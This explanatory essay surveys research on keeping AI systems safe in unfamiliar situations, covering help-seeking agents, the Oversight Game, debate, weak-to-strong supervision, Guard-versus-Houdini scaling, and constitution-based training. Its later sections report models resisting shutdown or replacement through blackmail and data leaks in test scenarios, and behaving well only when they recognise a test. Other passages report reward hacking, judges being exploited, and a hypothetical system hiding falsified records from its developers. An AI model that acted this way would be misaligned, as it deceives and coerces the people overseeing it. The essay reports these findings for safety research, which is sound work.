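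Asking a mentor for help passes Shah's test, because the system learns what people want far outside the training distribution by asking a person at the time. But the theorem assumes that the mentor always answers and never changes her policy, and it defines success as matching her. A mentor facing the semi-sentient teddy bears might have no settled view, and a system that copied her hesitant guess would still have zero regret.

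The measure of distance also has to reflect what matters to people. The final notice looks to the house-sitter much like any other letter, apart from a few words. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, which probably carries about the same cancer risk as a 3.1 mm spot. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a suitable measure would have to put the two far apart. The system doesn't need to know L or the whole measure, but it needs to know how far the current situation is from the nearest earlier one.

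### Doing well as well as staying safe

A system can avoid catastrophe and still achieve little. The 2025 paper extends the theory to systems that also pursue rewards, in environments where some actions lead to places the system can never leave. In its example, a system must choose between two unknown actions. One leads to "Heaven", where reward is high forever, and the other leads to "Hell", where reward is low forever. A system that learns only by trying actions can do no better than guess, but a mentor can tell it which one to take.

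Some earlier theories would count a system in Hell as successful, because it does as well as anyone could from there. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the system's total reward with what the mentor would have received from the same starting point, so choosing Hell adds to the system's regret at every later step. They prove that the average regret per step and the share of steps on which the system asks for help can both approach zero.

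They also say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. The number of questions grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. The table shows the resulting share of steps at which the system asks a question, ignoring constants.

| Dimensions | After a million steps | After a trillion steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 53% | 28% |
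| 100 | 93% | 87% |

Language models represent text in thousands of dimensions, so this bound would let such a system ask almost every time. The proof is for the worst case, in which the system starts with no data and has to cover the whole space with questions. An initial set of examples could considerably reduce the number of questions.

### When there is nobody to ask

A mentor may not always be available. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies a system that can only act or abstain. Abstaining always earns 0, while acting earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. Similar situations have similar rewards, and the paper measures how unfamiliar a situation is by its distance from a point where acting is known to be good.

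If every situation is far from that point, no algorithm can guarantee an average regret that approaches zero. Suppose there are 1,000 steps, all at distance 1,000. In one possible world, each action earns 1, so a system that never acts misses out on 1,000 in total. In another, each action earns 1 minus the distance, so a single attempt loses 999. The system can't find out which world it is in without risking that loss. Liaw and Plaut conclude that it should abstain every time.

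If the situations come from a fixed distribution, a cautious algorithm can do better. It acts only within a trusted region and stops acting wherever the evidence shows that doing so is harmful. Its average regret approaches zero, although the bound is most useful when situations have few dimensions.

This depends on abstaining being safe. A bank's software can usually decline a transaction, but a car at speed can't simply stop driving.

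### Agents that assume the worst

The pessimistic agent that Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2020 decides when to ask for help by comparing plausible models of the world, instead of measuring distance from the training data. It looks for the policy with the best result under the least favourable model, and can defer to a mentor. A more pessimistic agent considers more models.

Cohen and colleagues applied a similar idea to imitation in 2021. Their agent keeps the most probable models of the mentor and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models gives it. It uses the remaining probability to ask. Suppose a house-sitter has three models of what the owner would do with the final notice:

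| Model | Phone someone | Leave the letter |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 30% |
| B | 60% | 40% |
| C | 10% | 90% |
| Lowest | 10% | 30% |

The lowest probabilities add up to 40%, so the house-sitter asks 60% of the time. Once the answers have ruled out model C, the lowest values are 60% and 30%, so the house-sitter asks only 10% of the time. If one of the models is correct, the agent is never more likely to take an action without asking than the mentor would be to take it. Keeping more models makes it more likely that the correct one is included, but also leads to more questions.

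These agents can sometimes act without asking in very unfamiliar situations, because the models may all agree there. Plaut and colleagues' distance check would still lead the agent to ask. Agreement is reassuring only if the list of models includes the correct one. Plaut and colleagues add that calculating the models' probabilities can be impractical in complex environments. A short list of possible worlds avoids both problems but is often unrealistic.

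### The Oversight Game

In the other models, the person answers whenever the system asks, but in Overman and Bayati's Oversight Game, she also decides when to monitor the system. At each step, an existing policy proposes an action. The system chooses to "play" or "ask", while the person chooses to "trust" or "oversee". If the system asks and the person oversees, she can replace the action or shut the system down. Otherwise, the proposed action goes ahead.

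The main theorem says that if switching from asking to playing in one situation makes the system better off, it can't make the person worse off. It has two conditions. The first is that the game is a Markov potential game, in which a single shared function Φ, called the potential, records how much either player gains by changing their own behaviour:

$$V^{AI} = \Phi(\pi_{AI}, \pi_H) + U^{AI}(\pi_H), \qquad V^{H} = \Phi(\pi_{AI}, \pi_H) + U^{H}(\pi_{AI})$$

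Each V is a player's expected total reward, π_AI and π_H are the two players' policies, and each U is a part of a player's reward that only the other player can affect. The second condition, the ask-burden assumption, is that U^H doesn't fall when the system switches from asking to playing. This rules out cases where being asked gives the person a separate benefit.

Suppose the switch raises the system's total by 3. The system's own policy can't affect U^AI, so Φ must rise by 3. If U^H doesn't fall, the person gains at least 3. But if she valued the questions for their own sake and U^H fell by 5, she would lose 2 overall.

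The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the system and the person the same reward, but then the theorem is trivial, since anything that benefits one benefits the other. Overman and Bayati treat the conditions as design requirements, not as facts about existing systems. Their shared reward penalizes unsafe actions, asking and overseeing. They prove that if any safe pair of policies exists, one such pair needs the least oversight, and neither the system nor the person can reduce oversight further while staying safe. Someone still has to define which actions are unsafe, as with safety filters.

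An approximate version of the theorem applies when the rewards differ slightly. If each player's reward differs from a shared one by at most κ at every step, a switch that benefits the system can lower the person's total discounted reward by at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight on the next step's reward relative to this one's. With κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 40, so small differences can add up over a long period.

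Overman and Bayati first tested the game on a grid where they added lava to a route after training. The stand-in for the person could recognise lava but chose at random among the safe moves. The share of runs with violations fell from about 15% to zero, while the two players' intervention rates fell from about 50% to 28%. But the system learned where to ask by making mistakes and being penalised for them, which is possible in a simulation but not in the real world when the mistakes are irreparable.

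The second test used 144 scenarios in which an assistant has to use tools such as email or a smart lock. In one, a user asks it to place a first trade without saying what to buy or how much. Two copies of Qwen3-30B, a 30-billion-parameter language model, played the system and the person, so no real person took part. On 30 scenarios held out from training, the system asked for help in 99.4% of risky situations and 3.9% of safe ones. The test shows that models can learn when to ask about familiar kinds of risk, but it gives little evidence about unfamiliar ones because the held-out scenarios came from the same collection as the training ones.

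### Recognising the unfamiliar

All these methods depend on the system recognising when to ask. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm has to measure distances perfectly, which is like having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations. They describe building one as a major open problem.

A reward model's probabilities don't solve this. A 95% probability is a prediction of how many annotators would prefer one answer, not a measure of how reliable that prediction is. The model may predict the same 95% for an answer unlike anything in its training data, simply because the difference in rewards is 3.

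Developers can train several models and treat disagreement between them as a warning. But networks trained on the same labels can agree and all be wrong. This may have happened with HyRe's 100 heads when they were given a different kind of input. Distributional preference learning gives wide score ranges for jailbreaks, which is more encouraging, but it isn't yet clear when to trust those ranges.

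Even a good detector may not be good enough when errors can't be undone. Suppose a system faces 10,000 unfamiliar situations, and acting without asking for help carries a 1% risk of catastrophe in each.

| Unfamiliar situations detected | Missed | Chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000 | 0.004% |
| 99% | 100 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 10 | 90% |

Making the detector more sensitive also leads to more unnecessary questions. If it wrongly flags 1% of ten million ordinary decisions a day, people have to answer 100,000 extra questions. At a minute each, that is full-time work for about 200 people, who might start approving requests without reading them.

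Developers can require the system to ask before certain actions, such as deleting data or making large payments, however familiar the situation seems. This would catch some unfamiliar situations that a detector misses, but only for actions that someone has already recognised as dangerous.

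## Helping people judge what they cannot judge alone

Asking for help works only if the person asked understands the case well enough to give a good answer. A system might recognise an unfamiliar situation, stop in time and ask, and still get a bad one.

A situation can be new to the system or too hard for the overseer, and these problems don't always occur together. The final notice was new to the house-sitter, but the owner could have judged it in seconds. A 5,000-line change to a program may be routine for a coding assistant but too long for anyone to check properly. Hypothetical queries, random checks and requests for help deal with situations that are new to the system. Scalable oversight, helping people judge AI behaviour they could not judge unaided, deals with cases that are too hard for the overseer. It helps with new situations only if developers can also present those situations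 to the overseer, and it can't help people who understand the facts and still have no view.

Some decisions are both new to an AI system and hard for people to judge. Suppose the drug that lets people go without sleep goes on sale, and an AI system that schedules a hospital's staff proposes offering it to the night nurses. The system has never scheduled people who don't sleep. The hospital's director has to approve the plan, but she can't read 40,000 pages of trial data or work out how the offer would change everyone's shifts.

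### Recursive reward modelling

Leike and colleagues propose building up the director's ability to judge in stages:

1. People train agents on tasks they can judge directly, such as summarising one clinical trial.
2. These agents help people evaluate a harder task. The assisted verdicts train a reward model, which trains an agent for that task.
3. The new agent joins the helpers for a harder task still.

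At the hospital, one helper could summarise the trials, another could estimate how many nurses would take on extra shifts, and a third could search the contracts for terms that penalise refusal. The director reads their reports and rates the plan. Her ratings of many such plans train the scheduling system. She no longer needs to read the raw data, but she still decides how much pressure on the nurses is too much.

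Leike and colleagues assume that judging an answer is easier than producing one, though they admit this fails for yes-or-no questions. If the question is whether the drug is safe for nurses with asthma, checking a bare "yes" takes as much work as answering the question. They suggest also asking for an explanation, which is usually easier to evaluate.

The helpers have training distributions too. If the summarising agent learned from trials of ordinary medicines, it might leave out a symptom that appears only in people who have been awake for weeks. The director would then approve the plan on incomplete information, and her approval would train the scheduling system to treat such plans as good.

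### Debate

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, a person decides who is right, and training rewards the winner. The judge doesn't need to understand the whole problem, because the debaters narrow it down to something she can check.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One system submits a large change to a program, and another claims that a particular function returns the wrong value. The two systems trace their disagreement to a single call to a software library, and then to which version of the library is in use. A person can check the version without reading the rest of the code.

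The hospital's debate might go the same way. One system argues that the drug is safe for night nurses. The other replies that the trials left out people who work nights. The first cites a trial that included them, and the second says that it lasted only two weeks. The director opens the trial report to check how long the trial lasted. If an argument has a million steps and each exchange halves the part in dispute, 20 exchanges are enough to narrow the dispute to a single step.

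Irving and colleagues proved that a judge who can only make quick checks could, in principle, use a debate to settle any problem that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that when an AI system seems to solve very hard problems, it has probably learned something about the distribution they come from. If so, debaters may also argue badly about a drug unlike any in their training data, and the judge could miss a flaw because neither debater noticed it.

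### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

A dishonest debater can also break an easy question into hard ones. Suppose a number is the product of two huge primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but finding its factors would take far too long. The debater claims that it is prime, divides the smaller numbers into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. The opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't tell which to challenge, and so can't win that way. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and it came up unplanned in early experiments with people.

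Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the rules to deal with this. One system, the prover, gives an answer and breaks it into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only assigns each claim a probability of being true. The prover then picks a claim and labels its probability too high or too low. They repeat this on smaller and smaller claims until a person judges the last one. At each level, the prover gains in proportion to the estimator's error, but only if its label was correct.

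In the ten-range example, the estimator can give each claim a 10% chance of being false. Whichever claim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover hides another flaw the same way at the next level, the error there is about 1 point. So the prover gains little from an argument whose flaw it can't find.

An honest prover can still lose if its argument is fragile. Suppose 40 of 60 studies find a drug safe, and 10 of those 40, chosen at random, are wrong. Each of the 40 then has a 25% chance of being wrong, but the conclusion certainly fails because only 30 studies still support it, which is not a majority. The conclusion is 4 times as uncertain as each study, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this ratio ρ. For a chain of 100 steps that must all be correct, ρ is 100, because a 1% chance of error in each step can make it certain that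 at least one is wrong.

With d levels of claims, an honest prover with a stable argument can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1). Against a well-trained estimator, any prover's expected payoff is at most

$$\frac{P(\text{correct})}{\rho^{\,d+1}} + \eta$$

where P(correct) is how often the prover's answers are right, and η is an error that shrinks as the estimator does more computing. Developers could therefore use the prover's average payoff to tell whether its answers are reliable. With ρ = 4 and three levels, an honest prover can expect at least 1/256. If a prover earns that much and η is a hundredth of it, at least 99% of its answers are right.

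The guarantee can require a lot of computation. In the proof, the estimator's computation grows with 1/η², so making η ten times smaller multiplies it by 100. It also includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims at each level, and going from two claims to ten multiplies that factor by about 17 million. Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected an error in how an earlier version of the main theorem defined stability. If an honest prover can find only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects a correct answer, which is safer than accepting a wrong one but could leave the hospital with no usable advice.

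### How well judges do

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) tested debate on ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements over three short rounds. The five experiments had 507 participants, who each judged one case. The researchers recruited about equal numbers of people with correct and mistaken beliefs about the general topic.

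| Test with human judges | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One adviser arguing for one answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, then a question on a related subtopic | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate with weighted voting by several judges | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate helped, but there were only two statements to choose from, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The related-subtopic test matters most for new situations, because it measures whether what people learned from one debate carries over to another question. Carro and colleagues say that the benefit transfers, but their p-value for this test is 1.0, so the test provides no statistical evidence of this.

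The single adviser's failure matters in practice because, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, the overseer of a deployed system is often one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer.

Replacing people with weaker models gave mixed results. When the researchers didn't prompt the models with a prior belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, but the fall was not statistically significant.

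There is also some evidence for debate as a training method. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one model offers a solution, another criticises it, the first replies, and a judge model decides. Carro and colleagues call their results the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking compared with ordinary training on AI feedback. They cite a study in which debaters trained with a weaker judge got better at mathematics but learned to exploit the judge. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the models work together to reduce their disagreement to simple points that someone can check, which is meant to make the method less dependent on the judge.

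### Keeping a debater honest during use

A system that is honest in training may not stay honest in situations that training never covered. In 2025, Marie Buhl and colleagues sketched a safety case based on debate. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. According to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), inferring honesty from success in debate, as such safety cases do, requires further assumptions about training and deployment.

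Buhl and colleagues' sketch relies on training that continues during use. When people first ask about the sleep drug, the system may answer some questions wrongly. If developers keep putting a sample of its answers through debate, the judges' verdicts can correct it. As with the earlier regret bound, this is enough only if a few early answers can't cause a disaster. If developers stopped training at release, success in past debates would be weak evidence about answers on the new drug.

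Honesty would not prevent every risk either. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* warns that a debater could follow the rules and argue honestly, and still use the transcript to disclose information it shouldn't.

### Imitative generalisation

Imitative generalisation is a proposal by Christiano that deals directly with the choice between rules that fit the same data. According to *Notes on Learning the Prior*, he thinks neural networks generalise badly because they use the "wrong universal prior", meaning that the rules they favour are not the ones people would find plausible. His proposal has people judge the plausibility of the rules themselves:

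1. A model proposes sets of assumptions that people can read, and people judge how plausible each set is.
2. People use a set of assumptions to predict the answers in the training data. Other models learn to imitate both kinds of judgement, since people couldn't make all of them.
3. A search finds the set z that scores best on plausibility and fit together.
4. People use this set to judge a sample of the new cases, and a model learns to imitate their verdicts and judges the rest.

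With D for the training data, x for a case, y for its known answer and P_H for people's judgements, the search looks for

$$z^* = \arg\max_z\left[\log P_H(z) + \sum_{(x,y)\in D}\log P_H(y \mid x, z)\right]$$

At the hospital, the training data might be 10,000 past verdicts on staffing plans. One assumption is that an offer is acceptable if staff agree to it in writing. Another is that it is acceptable only if they can refuse without losing anything. If everyone who signed in the past could have refused freely, both assumptions fit every verdict. Suppose people find the second one 20 times as plausible. It then scores ln 20 ≈ 3 points higher, so the search chooses it. The data could still outweigh people's judgment. If the first assumption gave the actual verdict a 90% probability in each of four unusual cases and the second gave it only 30%, the first would gain 4 × ln 3 ≈ 4.4 points on the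 second, and the search would choose it instead.

The chosen set would also include facts the model had learned from the trials, for example that people on the drug react more slowly after ten days even though they feel alert. The director uses all this to judge the new plan. If nurses who refuse the drug would lose their night pay, she rejects the plan and can say what would have to change. A model then learns from her verdicts on a sample of similar plans, so it no longer has to extrapolate from decisions made before the drug existed.

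The assumptions have to be readable and also contain what the model has learned, which may be impossible. Describing a breed of dog in words well enough for someone to recognise it is much harder than showing them a few photographs. One suggestion is a neural network with labelled parts, but the labels could be wrong. If every husky in the training photographs stands on snow, a snow detector labelled "husky detector" fits the data perfectly, and someone would have to notice that it ignores ears and fur. People are also bad at judging whether thousands of interdependent claims are plausible.

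If the assumptions are too long for one person to use, debate could help her find the relevant parts. Beth Barnes, a researcher who worked on the proposal, discussed on the AXRP podcast how imitative generalisation could also improve debate. Some knowledge comes from patterns across a huge dataset, and without a readable summary, the debaters might have to go through the whole dataset to settle one question. Imitative generalisation is still a research proposal and has no working algorithm yet.

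### Training on the cases people can judge

A simpler approach is to train a system on cases that people can judge and hope it does well on harder ones. Researchers test this by training a model on easy questions and evaluating it on hard ones, or by having a weak model label the training data for a stronger one. The second test is called weak-to-strong generalisation.

Suppose a weak teacher is right 60% of the time. A strong student model trained on the teacher's labels scores 70%, while the same model trained on correct labels scores 80%. The student has closed half of the 20-point gap between its teacher and the model trained on correct labels. According to *Trust Functions* (2026), early studies found that students could surpass their teachers but generally didn't match models trained on correct labels. *DC-W2S* (2026) attributes the students' advantage over their teachers to better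 internal representations.

Newer methods try to use only the best labels. *Trust Functions* learns when to trust the weak teacher and describes the result as "near-lossless". *DC-W2S* picks the most useful examples from noisily labeled data on biological reasoning.

Researchers can measure success only if they know the right answers to the hard questions, and nobody would know them for the sleep drug. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) also casts doubt on whether training on checkable tasks will carry over to work that is hard to evaluate. Models already write well, but the paper attributes this to human feedback on similar writing tasks, not to transfer from mathematics and code. It predicts that the approach will fail where human feedback is unreliable.

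### Passing supervision up a chain of models

People might also supervise a slightly stronger model, then use that model to supervise a stronger one, and so on. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often this would work. They had language models play games in which a "Guard" tries to catch or resist a "Houdini", and rated them with Elo scores, the system chess players use. The Guard wins with probability

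$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

where E_G and E_H are the Guard's and the Houdini's ratings in that game. Equal ratings give 50%, and a Guard rated 400 points lower wins 9% of the time.

Supervising in smaller steps makes each step easier, but every step has to succeed. Suppose the rules of the game give a Guard a 400-point advantage, and the final model is 800 points stronger than the first Guard.

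| Number of steps | Chance that each succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 85% | 27% |

Engels and colleagues used their fitted ratings to find the best number of steps in four games. When the final model was 400 points stronger in general ability, success rates were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the social deduction game Mafia, 10.0% for finding hidden faults in code and 9.4% for a simulated escape from a company. All four rates were lower for even stronger models.

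Debate did best partly because stronger judges became more accurate while stronger debaters did not become more misleading. This was on a dataset of questions about common misconceptions, and on another dataset neither judges nor debaters improved much. The study assumes that the debaters oppose each other, but advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge. It also counts a model as trustworthy once a Guard has beaten it, although winning one game doesn't show that the Guard could correct the model's goals. The exact percentages therefore mean little, but the calculation shows how quickly a chain of moderately reliable steps becomes unreliable.

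### Making sense of mistaken feedback

So far, the aim has been to improve the overseer's verdict. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes learning even from verdicts based on a mistake.

In an early experiment, developers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. People watching the video sometimes approved because they thought the hand had grasped the ball, when it was only in front of the ball. Ordinary preference learning treats that approval as a preference for seeing the hand in front of the ball. If the system took into account what the viewers believed, it could infer that they like grasping.

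Lang and Forré describe each piece of behaviour by how strongly it shows certain features, such as "ball grasped". A person's feedback is the sum of these features as she believes them to be, each multiplied by how much she values it:

$$\text{feedback} = \sum_{\omega} \epsilon_{\omega} R_{\omega}, \qquad \text{true value} = \sum_{\omega} \lambda_{\omega} R_{\omega}$$

Here R_ω is the value of feature ω, ε_ω is how strongly she believes the feature is present, and λ_ω is how strongly it is actually present.

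Suppose a person gives 1 point to a clip in which she believes the hand grasped the ball, and −2 to one in which she believes it both grasped the ball and scratched the table. Grasping is then worth 1 and scratching −3, even if she was wrong about what happened in both clips. The system can work out that scratching the table without grasping the ball is worth −3, although nobody gave feedback on that outcome.

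If she never believes that the table is scratched, her feedback contains no information about scratches. Lang and Forré prove that the values are fully determined when her beliefs about what she has seen cover the possible combinations of features. Developers could ask her about hypothetical cases to cover the missing combinations.

Nobody has a list of all the features people care about, so Lang and Forré also prove that a richer model can replace the exact one. Its features must translate linearly into the person's own, in a way that matches her beliefs, and her feedback must still be varied enough to determine the values. They suggest building such a model from the internal features of a large AI model, but they haven't tested this.

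The method needs an accurate account of people's mistakes, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that observation alone can't supply one. If the nurses object to the sleep drug because of the pressure to take it, a system with a poor model of their beliefs might wrongly attribute their objection to a misunderstanding of the trial data.

### Whether the supervisor can keep up

AI helpers may not generalise as well as the system they help to supervise. Suppose a planning system and its AI supervisor both learn from plans that last a day, and the planner then becomes able to plan years ahead. Its long plans may be harmful, and the supervisor may approve them because it has only been tested on short ones.

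Christiano replies that whatever lets the planner generalise should let the supervisor generalise too. In his simplest version, both are part of the same network and learn from the same data, but one output proposes plans while the other answers people's questions about them. If the planner learns to reason about longer periods by repeating a step of reasoning, the supervisor can use the same step. If the planner finds out something by using a calculator or running an experiment, the supervisor gets the result too. Christiano therefore asks critics to name a mechanism that would help the planner but not the supervisor. He wants the supervisor's answers to be at least as accurate as the beliefs the planner acts on. Training could achieve this by having the supervisor report those beliefs, and would lead to another way of answering only if that scored better.

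However, the supervisor might well score better by saying what a well-informed person would believe than by reporting what the planner believes. People can grade it only on questions whose answers they can judge. On these, the two rules usually lead to the same answer, but where the graders are wrong, saying what a person would believe scores higher. The supervisor could therefore know that a five-year plan is dangerous and still give the reassuring answer a person would have given. Christiano recognises this problem, and much of his work concerns cases where the planner knows something that the supervisor doesn't use in its answers.

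Corrections don't necessarily prevent this. In an interview with AXRP, Christiano imagines a system that runs a warehouse and falsifies the delivery records. Its developers find out and add the case to the training data as an example of bad behaviour. The system might learn not to falsify records, or to prevent the developers from ever recording that it has done so. Both lessons fit the correction, and a supervisor trained on the same data could learn either one.

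A further objection is that the planner may build successors or become part of a larger system whose behaviour neither it nor its supervisor understands. Christiano answers that an aligned planner would try to align its successors, just as people try to align the planner. Critics doubt it would be good enough at this, because it might be more willing than people to take risks or might misjudge how hard the task is.

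Christiano's argument gives good reason to expect that the supervisor could know what the planner knows. It gives less reason to expect the supervisor to tell people what it knows, since that depends on which rule training selects. Imitative generalisation, if it worked, would help because people would choose the rule themselves.

### When overseeing makes people worse at it

All these methods still depend on people's judgement at some point. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that working with AI agents weakens that judgement. The paper builds on the "irony of automation", which Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so she is less prepared when she has to take over.

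They describe users who approve one request after another until they stop paying attention. They cite a study in which experienced developers assumed that a coding agent would do what its plan said and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Other studies link long-term use of AI to weaker critical thinking and loss of skill. This would matter most in situations far outside the training distribution, because they are rare and an overseer needs expertise to notice what is different about them.

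Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Tired overseers approve plans that read smoothly. If developers train on those approvals, the system learns to write smoother plans that people check even less. Similarly, if the sensor in the earlier drift example lost accuracy as fast as the error grew, it would always read zero and the controller would never correct anything.

This is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from other kinds of automation, users' own reports and early studies of people using AI for tasks such as writing essays. This evidence is enough to show that developers shouldn't assume an overseer's skill stays constant, but not how fast it declines or whether it declines in every kind of oversight. Approving an agent's requests all day is different from spending a week on one randomly chosen decision, which might keep a reviewer in practice.

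Mitchell and colleagues point out that a search engine returns results for people to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that people have to authorise as it works. This is their answer to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They partly accept that better tools and explanations would help, but add that people often don't read explanations closely, and that a wrong explanation can make people trust a system more.

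Their remedies include having overseers write down their own view before they see the agent's, rotating them between tasks, and having them regularly do the work without AI. Developers can also plant known errors in an agent's output and count how many an overseer catches. If she catches 45 of 50 in January and 30 of 50 in June, she needs a break or retraining, and developers should be cautious about training on her recent approvals. The planted errors can only be kinds that someone already knows about, so a good score doesn't show that she would notice a new kind.

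## Relying on trained values to carry over to new situations

People can see and correct only a small share of what a widely used AI system does. For the rest, developers rely on values they have trained into the system, using examples of good behaviour or written principles. They expect it to apply those values in situations where nobody has given feedback. Similarly, a homeowner might look for a considerate house-sitter instead of leaving instructions about every kind of letter that could arrive.

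To pass Shah's test, such a system needs a source of information beyond its training examples. For a language model, the most promising source is pretraining, the initial training on web text, which teaches it human concepts such as consent and fraud. As Leike and colleagues suggested, alignment training may then only need to pick out the concepts the model should act on.

For example, nobody has rated a plan to offer the sleep drug to night nurses, but people have written a great deal about employers whose staff can't afford to refuse an offer. A model that had learned to act on that concept could object to the plan without any feedback about the drug. But it couldn't learn from old texts what people come to want after years without sleep. The approach therefore passes Shah's test when a new situation combines familiar concepts. Otherwise, it passes only if the trained values lead the system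 to ask people.

### Teaching the reasons behind good behaviour

Some developers write down their principles. Anthropic trains its model Claude on a constitution, which describes the character the company wants Claude to have. OpenAI has a Model Spec, and it uses a method called deliberative alignment to train models to reason about written rules before they answer.

In a small experiment, the reasons given in such a document affected how a model generalized from examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B on synthetic documents about two different specifications. Both specifications endorsed the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, but one explained them by affordability and the other by attachment to American culture. The researchers then trained both copies on identical conversations about cheese. The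 copy taught about affordability preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the other took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

In the earlier example of two features that always go together, no amount of feedback could show which one mattered. Here, the documents determined which reason the model learned. But the cheese conversations were the same in both cases, so developers who had taught the wrong reason could not have discovered it from those conversations.

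Li and colleagues also tested the method on a safety problem in which a model works as a company's email agent and discovers that the company may replace it. The model can prevent this by leaking data or putting an employee in danger. The alignment training consisted of single exchanges with a user, with no tools and no threat of replacement. The table shows how often two open models took harmful actions.

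| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the alignment training | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the specification, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

The middle row imitates only the first stage of deliberative alignment, so it isn't a fair measure of OpenAI's full method. With up to 80,000 training conversations, Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents as with them, and both versions came close to zero. The documents mainly reduced the number of examples the model needed.

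The researchers then compared three specifications with the same five rules. One gave only the rules, one added the reasons for them, and one added detailed subrules. Both additions reduced harmful actions. Qwen2.5-32B reinterpreted a safety rule to justify doing harm in 20% of cases when trained on the bare rules, 12% with the subrules and 2% with the reasons.

### Anthropic's evidence

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic dealt with similar behaviour in its own models. Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. The researchers concluded that safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chat, had not adequately prepared the models to work as agents with tools, so in that setting they fell back on what they had learned in pretraining about AIs in dramatic stories. The models behaved worse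 when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

Researchers tried several kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often the model misbehaved in three dilemmas involving blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Size in tokens | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
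| Similar dilemmas, in which it also reasons about ethics | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

The second row is surprising because all of the about 10,000 examples showed an AI refusing to do almost exactly what the test tempted it to do. The last row is the best evidence that values can carry over. In those conversations a person faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice, but training on them changed what the model did when it faced a dilemma itself.

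Most of the benefit came from having Claude rewrite each piece of advice to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without this step, the rate was 19%. So the information about what the constitution implies in each case came largely from Claude's existing understanding of it, as we would expect from the argument from pretraining.

Training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well reduced the rate of blackmail in another test from 65% to 19%, though neither the documents nor the stories concerned blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. But the models gave different answers to "what does Claude think?" and "what do you think?", which suggests they had learned some of the constitution as facts about a character.

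These are a company's tests of its own models, mostly small and medium-sized ones. The setting was new to the model, but people have long agreed that blackmail is wrong. Kutasov and colleagues also don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to exploit a faulty reward.

In *Constitutional adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) report a similar effect with small add-ons to a model. They trained the add-ons on synthetic text that was consistent with a constitution and included no harmful requests or jailbreaks. The add-ons still made models more resistant to jailbreaks, especially in long conversations. Developers can turn the effect up or down during use, but turning it up makes the model less willing to help with harmless requests.

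### When a model recognises a test

A model might behave well in a test because it recognises the test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real cases but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 1%. Training that only raised its recognition of tests from 0% to 90% would look like a tenfold improvement in behaviour.

This is a practical problem with current models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes Astra as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. It also did better than Sol against automated attackers quite different from those in its training. But OpenAI lists the model's awareness of being evaluated as a limitation of these results. Six days after the release, it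 added that not observing failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

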